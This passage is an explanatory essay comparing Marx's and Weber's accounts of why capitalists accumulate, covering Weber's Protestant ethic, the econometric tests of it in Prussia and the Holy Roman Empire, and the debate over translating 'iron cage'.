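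Heinrich, Postone and others in their tradition tend to treat the rule of owners over workers as secondary to the rule of the market over everyone. Mau thinks each needs the other. The market can rule everyone only where most people have no property to live on. But a society could have propertyless workers without organising production through markets, so owners' rule over workers is necessary for the market's rule without guaranteeing it. On this view, the compulsion on owners comes from their relations with each other, which is close to what Brenner says.

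Palermo stands between the two camps. He calls competition the "enforcer of capital's laws" and argues that it can't be the source of profit, because it only divides among capitalists what workers have already produced. But he also calls it the "internal engine of innovation", since it forces owners to accumulate. For him capital and competition are "two sides of the same coin". His argument about profit is convincing if one accepts Marx's theory of surplus value. But it doesn't explain why owners reinvest, and his explanation of that relies on competition almost as heavily as Mandel's does.

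### Elster and Cohen on what counts as an explanation

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, objected to explaining owners' behavior by the needs of capital. In *Making Sense of Marx* (1985), he argued that explanations in social science must refer to what individual people want, believe and do. To the claim that owners reinvest because growth is in the nature of capital, Elster would respond by asking which people act on this requirement, and why.

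Elster did allow that a practice can persist because of benefits nobody intended, as long as a feedback loop lets those benefits sustain it. Reinvestment could persist this way. Suppose some mill owners reinvest out of ambition, some out of habit and some because they have no other use for the money. If reinvesting lowers costs, their mills survive while those of owners who spend their profits close, and after thirty years nearly every owner left in the trade reinvests. Alternatively, owners may foresee the danger and reinvest to avoid it. Either explanation would satisfy Elster without appealing to inner laws.

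The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a looser standard in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978) and in later exchanges with Elster. A functional explanation explains something by its useful effects, and Cohen thought people can have good grounds for accepting such an explanation before they know the mechanism behind it. Naturalists before Darwin could reasonably believe that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. Cohen applied the same reasoning to firms that grow because large-scale production is cheaper. If firms regularly grow where growth would cut their costs, that is evidence that the saving explains the growth, whether managers recognized the saving or the market eliminated the firms that stayed small.

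Elster replied that such a regularity might have some other cause. For example, banks might happen to lend freely in trades where costs are falling, and the loans might explain the growth. That is a good reason to keep looking for the mechanism, but Marx's cost-cutting example already supplies one for accumulation, so it matters less who is right here than in other parts of Marx's theory. Cohen's defence also supports only the claim that owners reinvest because reinvesting keeps their firms alive, whereas Arthur would need the claim that they reinvest because capital must grow.

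### One owner and no rivals

Suppose the mill owner buys out every other spinner, and then every farm, mine, bank and shop in the world. Everybody else still has to work for her in order to live. Would she go on accumulating?

Some socialists thought capitalism was heading this way. In *Socialism* (1922), Ludwig von Mises, who opposed them, quotes Karl Kautsky on a tendency for all means of production to become the property of "a single individual or company". Mises reads Marx as expecting the workers to revolt before that happened.

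In a note in the *Grundrisse*, Marx calls a universal capital with no other capitals facing it a "non-thing", because value exists only through exchange and this capital could exchange only with its own workers. If its owner pays £100 million in wages and the workers spend all of it in her shops, she gets £100 million back. Raising prices doesn't help, because the workers have no more money to spend, so without loans or old savings she can't make a profit in money. An ordinary capitalist wants to pay his own workers little and hopes that other capitalists pay theirs well, since those workers are his customers, but the universal capital's owner has no customers except her own workers.

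The sole owner can still gain in goods and labour. If producing what her workers consume takes two-thirds of their time, she can have them spend the other third on palaces, hospitals or new mills. Marx gives conflicting answers on whether building new mills would count as accumulation. In *Capital*, he says that many kinds of society expand their production, but that this is accumulation of capital only where the means of production face the workers as capital. He contrasts this with Indian peasants who farm their own land. The sole owner's workers have no land or tools, so on this view she seems to have capital. According to the *Grundrisse*, she has none, because nobody else has any.

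The sole owner could stop accumulating, and Mandel would expect growth to die down. On Brenner and Wood's account, she no longer depends on a market because she owns the land and the grain, which makes her more like a feudal lord than a manufacturer. Brenner thinks lords faced a different pressure, to build up armed followings in case other lords attacked them. A sole owner who feared a coup might similarly spend her surplus on guards.

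Readers who locate the drive in capital need not say that an owner without rivals must keep accumulating. If capital can exist only as many capitals, as Marx says and Arthur agrees, the drive disappears along with the rivals. In Mau's terms, the horizontal relation between capitals has gone, and the vertical relation between owner and workers has become harsher, since a worker who leaves this owner has no other to go to. Postone comes closest to predicting that accumulation continues. His treadmill could keep running if the owner went on measuring her wealth in labour time, but nobody would punish her if she stopped.

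Elster would ask what the last surviving owner wants. She may simply like to see the figures grow, as Chalmers's merchant does. There is some reason to expect this, because she outlasted a long competition that ruined owners who spent too freely. Her daughter, who inherits everything, hasn't been through that competition and may prefer to fund hospitals. Cohen's kind of explanation fails here too, since the business no longer needs reinvestment to survive.

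So Mandel is right that the compulsion to accumulate ends when the owner has no rivals left. But she may well keep building mills, and her reason must then come from her own aims, which his account of competition doesn't explain.

### An owner with a monopoly

An actual monopolist controls one trade, while other capitalists operate in the rest. Suppose the mill owner is the only maker of Marx's articles, which sell at 1s each, when the new method appears. She makes 1s profit on every twelve with the old method and would make 3s 6d with the new one. She will adopt the new method if she wants the extra money. But if she would rather not dismiss half her spinners, she can keep the old method and still make 1s on every twelve, which she couldn't do when a rival was charging 10d.

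If she does adopt it and sells the same quantity as before, she needs less capital, because twelve articles now cost 8s 6d to make instead of 11s. On Mandel's reading, she can spend the difference without losing out to a competitor. On Heinrich's, she will look for another trade to invest it in, because idle money doesn't grow. She could profit from other trades, but they don't threaten her business, so in Wood's terms they are an opportunity and no longer an imperative.

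Her position is less secure than the sole owner's, because capitalists in other trades can see her profits and may move into her trade. Marx also didn't expect monopoly to make capitalism secure. In the sixth notebook of the *Grundrisse* he writes that once capital begins to hold back development, it resorts to restrictions on competition, which appear to perfect its rule but are signs of its coming end. Palermo, drawing on Lenin, argues that competition continues to coerce owners, at a higher stage, after monopolies have replaced the old competitive markets.

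If the monopoly does hold, the mill owner can afford the ten-hour day on any of these readings. Whether she introduces it depends on whether only her rivals were stopping her or growth has become her own aim. While she had rivals, both kinds of owner would have run the mill the same way, so we can't tell from her conduct then which kind she is.

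## How did capitalism come to outlive the religious ethic behind it, according to Weber?

An owner who has no rivals left will keep expanding only if she wants to, and most of Weber's book explains how people came to want this. He traces the desire to Protestants who worked without rest because they were anxious about their souls, and who grew rich because their religion also discouraged them from enjoying the money. Later generations kept these habits after losing the faith, and by then, he thinks, competition was strong enough to impose them on people who had never shared that faith.

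### The mowers and the wish to earn more

Weber cites a mower who cut fewer acres when his pay rate went up as evidence that people do not naturally want to earn as much as they can. If they did, religion would not be needed to explain why.

An employer might decide to cut the rate instead. At three-quarters of a mark an acre, the same man would have to mow three and a third acres to earn his usual 2½ marks. According to Weber, employers believed in this method for centuries, and the Dutch writer Pieter de la Court held that people work only because they are poor and only as long as they are. But Weber says that a Silesian mower working as hard as he can covers little more than two-thirds as much land as a better paid and better fed man from Pomerania. Low pay also fails wherever the work needs skill, attention or care with expensive machines. He concludes that neither high nor low wages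 can make people work as if the work mattered in itself, and that only a long education can.

The example is weaker than its fame suggests. Weber says employers met this response surprisingly often, but he names no farm or year. A mower might also hold back because he suspects the employer will cut the rate again once he shows how much he can mow. Still, Weber needs to show only that some people choose more rest when offered more money, which is easy to believe.

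The mower could also act on his preference because his employer, who wanted the harvest in before the weather changed, kept him on. If other men had been waiting to take his place, he might have had to mow more whether or not he wanted the extra money. We can't tell from his case whether he could have kept acting on that preference under competition.

### From the calling to the savings

Weber traces the idea of work as a calling to Martin Luther's translation of the Bible. Medieval Catholics had ranked the monk's life above the ordinary person's. Luther came to think that monks were selfishly avoiding their duties, and that the only way to please God was to do the work that came with one's place in the world. This gave a cobbler's work a religious importance it had never had.

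Luther's idea of a calling gave a weaver no reason to expand his business. Luther thought that people should stay in the station where God had put them, and he took the pursuit of gain beyond one's needs as a sign that a person lacked God's grace. A weaver could serve God well by weaving as much as his father had. Weber therefore calls Luther's version "at best of questionable importance" for the problem he is studying, and turns to the followers of John Calvin and to the English Puritans.

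Calvinists believed that God had already decided whom he would save and that nothing a person did could change the decision. A believer who took this seriously would badly want to know whether he was among the saved. Working hard could not earn him salvation, but Weber argues that Puritans came to see steady, methodical work as the surest evidence of genuine faith, and unwillingness to work as a symptom of lacking grace. The reasoning is odd, since the believer produces the evidence himself, but it is easy to see how it could preoccupy him. An idle week would suggest that he was not saved, and the reassurance from a week of hard work would not last, because he might be idle the week after.

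Weber relies mainly on Richard Baxter, a seventeenth-century English minister whose *Christian Directory* told Puritans how to live. Baxter treated wasting time as the deadliest of sins, including time spent on idle talk, luxury or more sleep than health requires. Rich people had to work too, even though they did not need the money. If God showed a man a lawful way to earn more and he chose a less profitable one, he was refusing to be God's steward. Baxter allowed his readers to "labour to be rich for God, though not for the flesh and sin". His rules did not let people stop working because they had enough, as the mower in Weber's example did.

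The same religion restricted what people could do with the money. Puritans accepted comfort, and even sport if it kept a person fit for work, but they condemned display, gambling and the theatre. They saw a rich man as a trustee who would have to account to God for every penny. Suppose a Puritan clothier makes £200 a year and lives on £80. He can't in good conscience spend the other £120 on a grand house or a nobleman's way of life, so he buys more wool. Weber calls the result "accumulation of capital through ascetic compulsion to save". He adds that seventeenth-century English writers similarly attributed the greater capital of the Dutch to the fact that new fortunes in Holland did not regularly go into land.

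None of the reformers intended this. Weber says that they cared only about saving souls, and that they had not foreseen many of the economic results and would not have wanted them.

A minister's handbook is evidence of what the minister wanted, not of how people behaved, and Baxter may have preached so passionately against idleness because he saw so much of it. Weber admits that he cannot show statistically how much the limits on spending increased saving. He thinks this effect mattered less than Puritanism's support for an orderly, calculating way of running a life and a business.

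### John Wesley's problem

Weber quotes at length a passage in which John Wesley, who founded Methodism in eighteenth-century England, fears that "wherever riches have increased, the essence of religion has decreased". Wesley reasoned that religion makes people hard-working and frugal, that such people become rich, and that riches bring pride and love of the world. He therefore did not see how any religious revival could last. In medieval monasteries, too, discipline had created wealth, which then undermined the discipline.

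Wesley wanted Methodists to keep working hard and avoiding waste, so he advised them to gain all they could and save all they could, but also to give all they could. Giving would have protected their faith, but it would also have prevented accumulation, because a clothier who gives away his £120 has nothing left to put into wool. Weber mentions the advice without saying how many people followed it, but his account requires that most of them kept a good deal of their money.

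Weber thinks these movements generally had their full economic effect only after the religious excitement had peaked. Benjamin Franklin is his example of the ethic that remained. Franklin's strict Calvinist father had drummed into him a proverb promising that a man diligent in his business would stand before kings. Franklin himself was a deist, who believed in God without much of the doctrine. His advice to tradesmen calls for the same hard work, frugality and careful use of time as Baxter's ethic, but it no longer rests on anxiety about salvation.

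It isn't obvious why the habits should outlast the faith. Wesley expected rich Methodists to give in to "the desire of the flesh", and anyone who does will presumably stop saving. Weber partly concedes the point, saying that people who were already rich, even Quakers, often dropped the old ideals, and that the most genuine Puritans were small tradesmen and farmers on their way up. Competition can still preserve the habits in a trade, even if they don't last in any one family, as long as ambitious newcomers keep arriving and the comfortable families have to keep up with them or give way.

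Businessmen also came to feel less guilty about profit. Weber reports that rich people in the Middle Ages often left large sums to the Church when they died, and sometimes gave money back to former debtors, because they suspected that their profits had been sinful. After the Puritans, a businessman who stayed within the law could make money and feel that he was doing his duty.

### How one young merchant ended the easy life

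Weber's best illustration of a change in conduct is his story of the easygoing cloth merchants, or "putters-out". Peasants came to the merchants' towns with cloth, often woven from thread or flax they had produced themselves. The merchants checked its quality and paid the customary price. Middlemen then came to their warehouses to buy, or ordered by letter, and the merchants rarely went out to find customers. This helps to explain their five- or six-hour days.

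The business was capitalist in form, but custom set the merchant's rate of profit, his hours, his dealings with the weavers and his circle of customers. Weber uses the case to distinguish the form of a business from the spirit in which its owner runs it. Franklin, conversely, had the spirit of capitalism while his printing shop was still organised like any craftsman's workshop.

The young man who ended this way of life supervised his weavers so strictly that he turned them "from peasants into labourers". He also sold to the final buyers as directly as he could and adapted the cloth to what they wanted.

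His lower prices drove some merchants out of business. Others kept to the old ways and had less to spend. Suppose each merchant used to sell 1,000 pieces a year at a profit of two thalers each, and so made 2,000 thalers. The young man cuts his profit to one thaler a piece, sells 3,000 pieces and makes 3,000 thalers. An older merchant who matches the new price but still sells only 1,000 pieces stays in business on 1,000 thalers, half his old income.

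Weber stresses that this change took little equipment or money. Often there was no factory or mechanical loom, and in several cases he knew of, it began with "a few thousands of capital borrowed from relations". He infers that people with the new spirit find the capital they need, but that capital without the spirit does not produce the change. This slightly overstates the case, since a merchant's son could borrow a few thousand from his relations far more easily than a peasant weaver could. But the story does count against the idea that owners start competing hard only when a large new investment or a machine forces them to.

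The innovator also faced mistrust, moral indignation and sometimes hatred from his neighbours. Weber knew of several cases in which people invented legends about shady episodes in the innovator's past. He thought only someone of unusually strong character could have stayed calm, kept the confidence of his customers and workers, and done so much more work than his competitors.

However, Weber does not describe the young man in the story as devout. He says that by his own time people filled with the spirit of capitalism tended to be indifferent or hostile to the Church. The story therefore supports his claim that a change in conduct can set off the competitive pressure, but not his claim about where such conduct first came from.

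### What selection cannot explain

Once the young merchant has changed his methods, competition forces his rivals to adapt or go out of business. Weber described this as capitalism educating and selecting the people it needs. If this happened in many trades over several generations, it would produce a business class that works without stopping, even if hardly any of its members believed that God required it.

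Weber argues that competition can explain why this way of life spread but not how it arose, because it can favour a way of life only if some people already live that way. He adds that it must have begun "as a way of life common to whole groups", and not only in isolated individuals. He thinks religion explains how this happened.

Weber uses two comparisons to show that economic conditions alone can't explain the ethic behind capitalism. The first is between New England and some of the southern colonies. Preachers, graduates, craftsmen and small farmers founded the New England colonies for religious reasons, and people were complaining about calculating, profit-seeking New Englanders as early as 1632, before a capitalist order existed there. Large capitalists founded the southern colonies as business ventures, yet capitalism developed much less there. The second comparison is between Florence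 in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries and Pennsylvania in the eighteenth. Florence was the financial centre of Europe, but its moralists at best tolerated money-making. Franklin preached money-making as a duty in Pennsylvania, where money was so scarce that trade was in danger of falling back into barter.

These comparisons make it hard to believe that attitudes simply reflect the state of the economy, but they don't show that religion made the difference, because New England and the South also differed in climate, crops and the use of slaves. Weber's insistence that the new spirit had to be shared by whole groups is also hard to reconcile with his own story of one young man who changed a trade. He could reply that the young man needed weavers who would accept strict supervision. He reports that in the eighteenth century other workmen destroyed the tools of Methodists, apparently because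 the Methodists were so willing to work. A lone employer with the new spirit would have achieved little if all his workers had been like the mowers.

### Testing the history

Economists have tested Weber's thesis mainly in Germany, where Catholics and Protestants lived under similar laws. The usual test is whether Protestant places became richer, which is broader than anything he claimed. He thought it "foolish and doctrinaire" to claim that the spirit of capitalism could have come only from the Reformation, or that the Reformation created capitalism. He wanted to know whether, and how much, religion had helped shape and spread that spirit. But if religion helped a great deal, some effect should show up in the economy.

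Becker and Woessmann (2009), in *Was Weber Wrong?*, looked for an effect of Protestantism on incomes in the 452 counties of Prussia, using the 1871 census and tax, job and school records from the following years. Simply comparing more and less Protestant counties could mislead, since poorer places may have been more likely to become Protestant. They therefore used distance from Wittenberg, Luther's town, because Protestantism had spread outwards from there. A county's Protestant share was 9.5 percentage points lower for every 100 kilometres from Wittenberg. If distance from Wittenberg affected incomes only through religion, comparing counties by distance reveals the effect of religion.

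On this method, an entirely Protestant county paid 0.59 mark more income tax per head than an entirely Catholic one, a gap of about 30 per cent of the average. Its literacy rate was also 18.9 points higher. Becker and Woessmann suggest that Protestants did better because Luther wanted everyone to read the Bible, and the same skill let them read contracts. When they deducted the income that literacy would plausibly bring, most of the gap disappeared and the rest was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A work ethic would then explain little of the gap. But as they acknowledge, their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect from something other than literacy.

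Edwards (2017), in *Did Protestantism Promote Economic Prosperity via Higher Human Capital?*, reanalyzed the figures for 334 of the counties and rejected the literacy explanation. He objects that the estimated effect of Protestantism should not have shrunk when literacy was taken out. This seems wrong, because one would expect a smaller effect if Protestantism raised incomes by teaching people to read. His stronger objection is that a county's distance from Wittenberg is closely tied to its distance from Berlin and to its region, which could affect its economy independently of religion.

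After allowing for region, Edwards found that Protestantism raised literacy by about half as much as the earlier estimate. With literacy held constant, Protestantism had no clear effect on income tax, but Protestant counties still paid their teachers more and had more of their workers in industry and services. Something other than reading might therefore have helped Protestants, but the figures don't show whether it was a work ethic.

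In *Weber Revisited* (2020), Kersting, Wohnsiedler and Wolf suspected that religion and literacy were both proxies for nationality. Many Prussian Catholics were Poles, and the German state discriminated against Poles in schooling, public jobs and land policy. Within the same county, Catholics and Protestants were almost equally literate, except where many Poles lived. Incomes and savings also differed between Germans and Poles, but not between Protestants and Catholics.

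The result on savings bears directly on the "ascetic compulsion to save". Kersting and colleagues used deposits per head in Prussian savings banks for five years between 1875 and 1904, and found no significant effect of Protestantism, even when they separated Lutherans from Calvinists. This counts against the view that Protestants of that time were unusually thrifty. It counts less against Weber's history, which places the religious pressure to save two centuries earlier, and Kersting and colleagues say that their results do not rule out effects in that period. Savings deposits are also a poor measure of saving by people like the young cloth merchant, who put his profits into his own business.

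Cantoni (2013), in *The Economic Effects of the Protestant Reformation*, also covers earlier centuries. He followed the populations of 272 cities in the Holy Roman Empire from 1300 to 1900, assuming that a thriving city attracts people. Local rulers usually chose the religion and imposed it on their subjects, so hard-working people did not sort themselves into Protestant cities. Protestant and Catholic cities grew almost identically. After the Reformation the average difference was about 2 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero. For individual years, the largest effects consistent with his data would make Protestant cities 22 to 49 per cent bigger, whereas a similar study found that an Atlantic port made a city two to three times as big.

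Most Protestants in these tests were Lutherans, who made up 94 per cent of Prussia's Protestants just before the churches merged in 1817. Since Weber thought that Luther's idea of a calling encouraged people to stay as they were, a weak result for Lutherans doesn't refute him. Cantoni therefore looked separately at the 21 Calvinist cities in his data and found no advantage there either. That is a small sample, and he allows that smaller sects might have been different. None of these figures cover the Puritans of England and New England, on whom most of Weber's argument rests.

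Competition could also hide Protestantism's effect on growth. If a Protestant merchant changes his methods and his Catholic rivals have to copy him, both their cities will grow and a comparison will show no difference. Cantoni checked for this by testing whether the gap between Protestant and Catholic cities was smaller where they lay within 100 kilometres of each other, and found that it was not. Copying over longer distances remains possible, but a theory becomes hard to test if it explains away every missing difference like this.

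On this evidence, Protestantism in general did not make German places much richer. The evidence against Weber's narrower claim about Calvinists and Puritans is less clear, but that claim has little statistical support. Readers who accept it must rely mainly on sermons, memoirs and a persuasive story.

### If Weber was wrong about the origins

Weber thinks that the capitalism of his day no longer needs believers, and he keeps this claim separate from his claim about its religious origins. Even if religion had played no part in those origins, a manufacturer in 1905 would still have had rivals who could undersell him, whatever their ancestors had believed. The claim about the present depends on somebody starting to compete hard and on rivals who cannot ignore him. The first competitor might be devout, ambitious or in debt. He could also be one of Robert Brenner's English tenant farmers, who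 had to outbid their neighbours to keep their land.

The Puritans are Weber's main example of people who took up a practice for their own reasons and left it to successors who no longer had those reasons but could not give it up. His image of the iron cage depends on that contrast. If the practice never came from religion, Weber can still explain competitive pressure, but he loses his example of an ethic that helped build the system that then made it unnecessary.

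The survival of the old ethic would also complicate Weber's account. Kersting and colleagues cite work by Jörg Spenkuch, who found some evidence in survey data that Protestants in Germany today work longer hours than Catholics because they think differently about work. An owner might work late out of conviction or out of fear of her rivals, and her hours alone don't show which. Weber could still be right that capitalism no longer needs such convictions, but the long hours of people who hold them would not be evidence for his claim.

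Confirming the history would not establish the claim about the present either. Weber supports that claim with the example of the cloth merchants and a general statement, which he makes in two versions. Early in the chapter he says that a manufacturer who keeps acting against the rules will "inevitably" be eliminated. Later he says that whoever does not adapt must go under, "or at least cannot rise". The second version is much weaker, and it fits his own story better. The merchant living on 1,000 thalers instead of 2,000 has not risen, but he still has his business and perhaps his leisure.

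## What is Weber's iron cage, and is it the compulsion Marx described?

The cloth merchant who kept his old habits on half his old income still had some choice. The iron cage Weber describes in the closing pages of his book leaves people less choice, and it also binds those who have never owned a business. It overlaps with the compulsion Marx described, but Weber traces it to machines, offices and specialised work as well as to competition, so he expects much of it to outlast private ownership.

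### The closing pages

"The Puritan wanted to work in a calling; we are forced to do so," Weber writes. By "we" he means everyone born into the modern economy, including people with no interest in making money. To earn a living, a schoolteacher or a railway clerk has to take up one narrow occupation and stick to it, much as a mill owner does. The Puritan accepted the same restriction for God's sake. Weber also finds in Goethe's late works the idea that people can achieve something only if they specialise and give up the hope of developing every side of themselves.

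Weber attributes the force here to "the technical and economic conditions of machine production" and doesn't mention rivals. Unlike Marx with the twelve articles, he doesn't work through the steps, but some are easy to supply. A steam-powered mill runs properly only if the spinners start when the engine starts, the cotton arrives on time and somebody keeps the accounts. Each person has to follow a routine that nobody can vary alone, and the routine would be much the same whether the mill had a hundred competitors or none.

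Weber says this order will perhaps determine people's lives "until the last ton of fossilized coal is burnt". He pictures the system ending because its fuel runs out rather than because people decide to end it, though this is hardly a forecast.

Weber's image of the cage comes from a remark by Baxter, who thought that concern for worldly goods should lie on a believer's shoulders like a light cloak that he could throw off at any moment. Weber says that fate turned the cloak into an iron cage. A Puritan clothier who puts his savings into wool may decide that God wants him to preach instead. He can then let the business shrink, and no competitor will punish him as long as the trade keeps to its customary ways. His great-grandson inherits the business in an age of power looms, but doesn't share his faith. He has no religious reason to reinvest, yet he may lose his customers if he doesn't.

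Weber says that the religious spirit has escaped from the cage, though he adds "whether finally, who knows?" The idea of duty in one's calling has outlived the religious belief behind it. When people can't connect their work with any higher value, and don't feel it simply as economic compulsion either, they generally stop trying to justify it. In the United States, where he thinks the pursuit of wealth has gone furthest, it often takes on the character of a sport. An American who makes money for sport would not think that anyone was forcing him to do it.

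Weber says nobody knows who will live in the cage in future. New prophets may arise, or old ideas and ideals may be reborn. If neither happens, he expects "mechanized petrification", a rigid society of narrow specialists and pleasure-seekers who believe they have reached the summit of civilisation. These possibilities all concern the people inside the cage, and Weber doesn't say that even a prophet would free them. He stops there because he thinks a historical study should not make judgments of value and faith. His most famous pages are a short speculation at the end of a book about something else, and he offers no evidence for them.

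### A cage or a shell

Weber's phrase is *stahlhartes Gehäuse*. In *The "Iron Cage" and the "Shell as Hard as Steel"* (2001), the sociologist Peter Baehr argues that "shell as hard as steel" is a better translation than "iron cage" and that the difference matters.

Talcott Parsons, the American sociologist who used the phrase "iron cage" in his 1930 translation of Weber, gave two accounts of where he got it. In 1975 he called it a rather free translation and said he did not remember having John Bunyan in mind. Four years later he was fairly sure that he had looked up Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* while translating, and that it had influenced him. In Bunyan's story, a man has turned away from God, and God has shut him in an iron cage. He sits with his eyes on the ground, sighing as if his heart would break.

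Baehr thinks that Weber had almost the opposite kind of person in mind. In the German, the sentence about specialists and pleasure-seekers describes the "last men", which Parsons translated as the "last stage" of a development. The phrase comes from Friedrich Nietzsche, who imagined the last men as comfortable, mediocre and sure that they were happy. Such people would not lament being in a cage, because they would not notice that they were in one.

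The word "cage" also spoils Weber's metaphor, which starts with a cloak, because nobody wears a cage. If he had wanted a cage, he could have written *eiserner Käfig*. Baehr also thinks the choice of steel matters, because steel is a human invention, was mass-produced only from the 1850s, and can be flexible as well as hard. This seems the weakest part of his case, since "hard as steel" is an ordinary expression in German and Weber may not have been thinking about the metal itself.

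A cage takes away a person's liberty but leaves her wishes and abilities as they were, so she would walk out unchanged if somebody opened the door. A shell, however, is part of the animal. The sociologist David Chalcraft, on whom Baehr draws, adds that a shell shelters as well as constrains, and lets its owner move about and make some choices. If the mill owner still wants the ten-hour day but can't afford it, she is under pressure on her conduct, and the cage is a good image for that. If she no longer sees why anyone would want it, the shell is the better image, because her wishes themselves have been formed by her situation.

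The noun *Gehäuse* alone can't settle which Weber meant. It can mean a snail's shell, but it can also mean a clock case, from which the works can be removed unharmed. Weber also uses it early in the book, in a passage about market pressure and how manufacturers who defy the market's rules are displaced and go out of business. In 1917 he used it again for a future "serfdom" to which people might have to submit powerlessly, which sounds much like a prison. Weber's remarks on the "last men" support Baehr's reading more strongly than the dictionary meanings of *Gehäuse* do.

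Richard Swedberg, another Weber scholar, told Baehr that he sees the suffering of the ordinary industrial worker in the image. Baehr doubts this, because for most of his life Weber cared little about ordinary people's comfort and a great deal about what kind of people a society produces. In his inaugural lecture of 1895, which Anderson also quotes in *Habitus and personality in the work of Max Weber*, Weber said that political economy is above all about "the quality of human beings" reared under given conditions. He worried less that people would be miserable than that they would be satisfied with too little. Baehr still grants that "iron cage" conveys a sense of confinement that Weber intended, and he admires it as a coinage in its own right.

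### Accounts and offices

Weber explained the constraint more fully in the work he left unfinished when he died in 1920. Part of it appeared in English as *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1947).

In that work he treats *capital accounting* as central to modern business. An owner values everything the business has at the start of a period, values it again at the end, and counts the difference as profit or loss. She makes the same comparison with estimates before she starts anything new. Suppose the mill owner's business is worth £10,000 in January and £10,900 in December, and she reckons that with a ten-hour day it would have been worth only £10,300. By her estimate, the shorter day costs £600 a year. Accounting alone doesn't force her to do anything, so she can still decide that the shorter day is worth the money. But her partners and her bank can do the same calculation,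 and her books contain no figure for the spinners' health to set against the £600.

Weber calls an economy *formally rational* to the extent that people can calculate in numbers and actually do so. Whether it is *substantively rational* depends on how well it provides people with goods, judged by some ultimate value such as equality, military strength or the salvation of souls. The two can conflict. Suppose a mill can spend £40 making either coarse cloth for 500 poor families, who will pay two shillings each, or fine cloth for 50 rich families, who will pay thirty. The coarse cloth brings in £50 and the fine cloth £75. By capital accounting, the fine cloth is the better choice, but someone whose aim was to keep people warm would choose the coarse. Weber stresses that production follows the wants of people who can pay, not wants as such.

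Weber also thinks capital accounting is most exact when owners can freely hire, dismiss and command workers. The greatest possible formal rationality therefore requires workers to submit to owners. Weber calls this a substantive irrationality of the modern order, and Marx would have agreed.

The sociologist Isabelle Darmon (2011), in *No 'New Spirit'?*, collects what Weber's later writings say about why people keep working in such an economy. Those without property work because they and their dependants may otherwise have nothing to live on. Weber's word for this, *Sorge*, means both worry and care, so the responsibility a spinner feels for her children also ties her to the mill. Owners risk their capital and hope for gain. They also want to prove their ability, and they enjoy making their own decisions and having power over others. Weber adds that both groups adjust inwardly to their work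 in a way that goes beyond calculation.

Weber tried to get evidence about this adjustment. Between 1907 and 1911 a German association for social policy surveyed industrial workers, and in his instructions to the researchers he asked what sort of people large-scale industry "stamps" with its own characteristics. Workers often seemed willing to move to another firm or town but reluctant to change the kind of work they did. He thought some of them might have become attached to the task, perhaps because they felt mastery over the machine. But a weaver on piece rates loses money while she learns a new task, so her reluctance might be purely financial. Weber therefore told the researchers that a worker's choice between tasks would be revealing only where changing did not reduce earnings. He was posing questions that evidence could answer, not reporting findings.

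Darmon concludes that, for Weber, established capitalism needs no ethical belief from anyone, yet doesn't turn people into calculating machines. So a mill owner who has come to love competing and commanding for their own sake may open a fourth mill even when her accounts give her good reason not to. The character she has formed under capitalism can then push her to expand more than competition requires, and a more cautious rival may profit from her mistake.

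Bureaucracy is the other part of the constraint. Weber applied the term to large modern firms as well as government offices. He called such firms unequalled models of strict bureaucratic organisation, with trained specialists, fixed responsibilities, written rules and ranks. In a passage from 1917 that Baehr quotes, he described a machine as "congealed spirit", because people have built their plans into it and it then sets the pace of their day. He called a bureaucracy a living machine of the same kind. He thought nobody could break the power of trained officials once a whole population depended on them for its basic needs. Many officials would not want that power broken. According to Darmon, Weber thought they come to serve the firm or the state as a cause, and put real energy into carrying out its rules.

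### A master, a slave and a savings bank

Weber also doubted that an owner's moral convictions could have much effect in a developed market. In *The Sociology of Religion*, another part of the same unfinished work, he argues that any personal relationship, "even including complete enslavement", can be subject to ethical demands, because how the parties treat each other depends on what they want to do. A priest can tell a slave owner to feed his slaves properly, and the owner can obey. Weber is pointing out that the demand can be addressed to a particular person, not defending slavery.

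Weber contrasts this with a savings bank that lends on mortgage. Suppose a village moneylender has lent a farmer £50, and the farmer falls ill. The moneylender can look at him and decide to wait a year. If the farmer owes the £50 to a bank, the money belongs to several hundred depositors who have never heard of him, and the clerk who handles the loan has no right to be generous with it. Weber thinks that charity between the depositor and the farmer is impossible even in principle. He says the same about shareholders and factory workers, and about tobacco importers and plantation workers abroad.

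In a chapter of *Economy and Society* on the power of priests, Weber calls the position of the worker or the mortgage debtor under capitalism "masterless slavery". He says one can object ethically to the institution, but not in principle to the conduct of any individual in it, whether he commands or obeys, because his situation dictates the essentials of that conduct. If he acts otherwise, he faces economic ruin, which would do no good to anyone. Weber therefore thinks an employer who breaks the rules for ethical reasons achieves nothing. If he pays above the going wage, he loses his customers to a firm that doesn't, and closes, and his workers have to apply for jobs at the other firm. Darmon quotes Weber's description of such an order as "neither ethical, nor anti-ethical, but simply non-ethical".

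This is the closest Weber comes to Marx, who also held individual capitalists less responsible than the relations they live in. But Weber treats two constraints with different causes as one. The depositor can't be charitable to the farmer because they are strangers, which would be true even if the country had only one bank. The employer can't pay more because a rival will undersell him, a constraint that depends on his having rivals. Weber also overstates the constraint on the employer. An owner who makes £900 a year can spend £600 of it on a shorter working day for her spinners and stay in business, at least until her rivals' costs fall. Even if she fails after ten years, the spinners will have worked shorter days until then.

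Real markets are also less impersonal than this. According to *Max Weber on the Market's Impersonality and Ethic*, a paper in the journal *Max Weber Studies*, Weber leaves personal ties out when he defines the pure market in *Economy and Society*, but he describes the actual dealings of buyers and sellers as both personal and impersonal. His young cloth merchant, for example, borrowed from his relations and called on his customers in person. In *The Sociology of Religion*, Weber explains that medieval bishops could borrow easily because a bishop who broke his oath to a lender risked excommunication. He compares their credit with that of the army lieutenants and fraternity students of his own day.

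Weber could reply that the pure market is an *ideal type*, a deliberately simplified model that nobody should expect to find in the world. That is fair, but then the ruin of owners who break the market's rules is also part of the model. If the mill owner's customers have known her for twenty years, they may pay a penny a pound more for her yarn. On 120,000 pounds of yarn a year, that comes to £500, most of the cost of her shorter day. They are less likely to pay sixpence more. Personal ties give an owner some room to break the rules, and how much will vary from trade to trade.

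Stein and Storr (2016), in *The Nature of the Market in Mises and Weber*, find that Weber and Ludwig von Mises, one of capitalism's firmest defenders, both describe the market as impersonal and as following a logic of its own. So a reader can accept what Weber says about the constraint without sharing his gloom about it.

### Where Marx and Weber part

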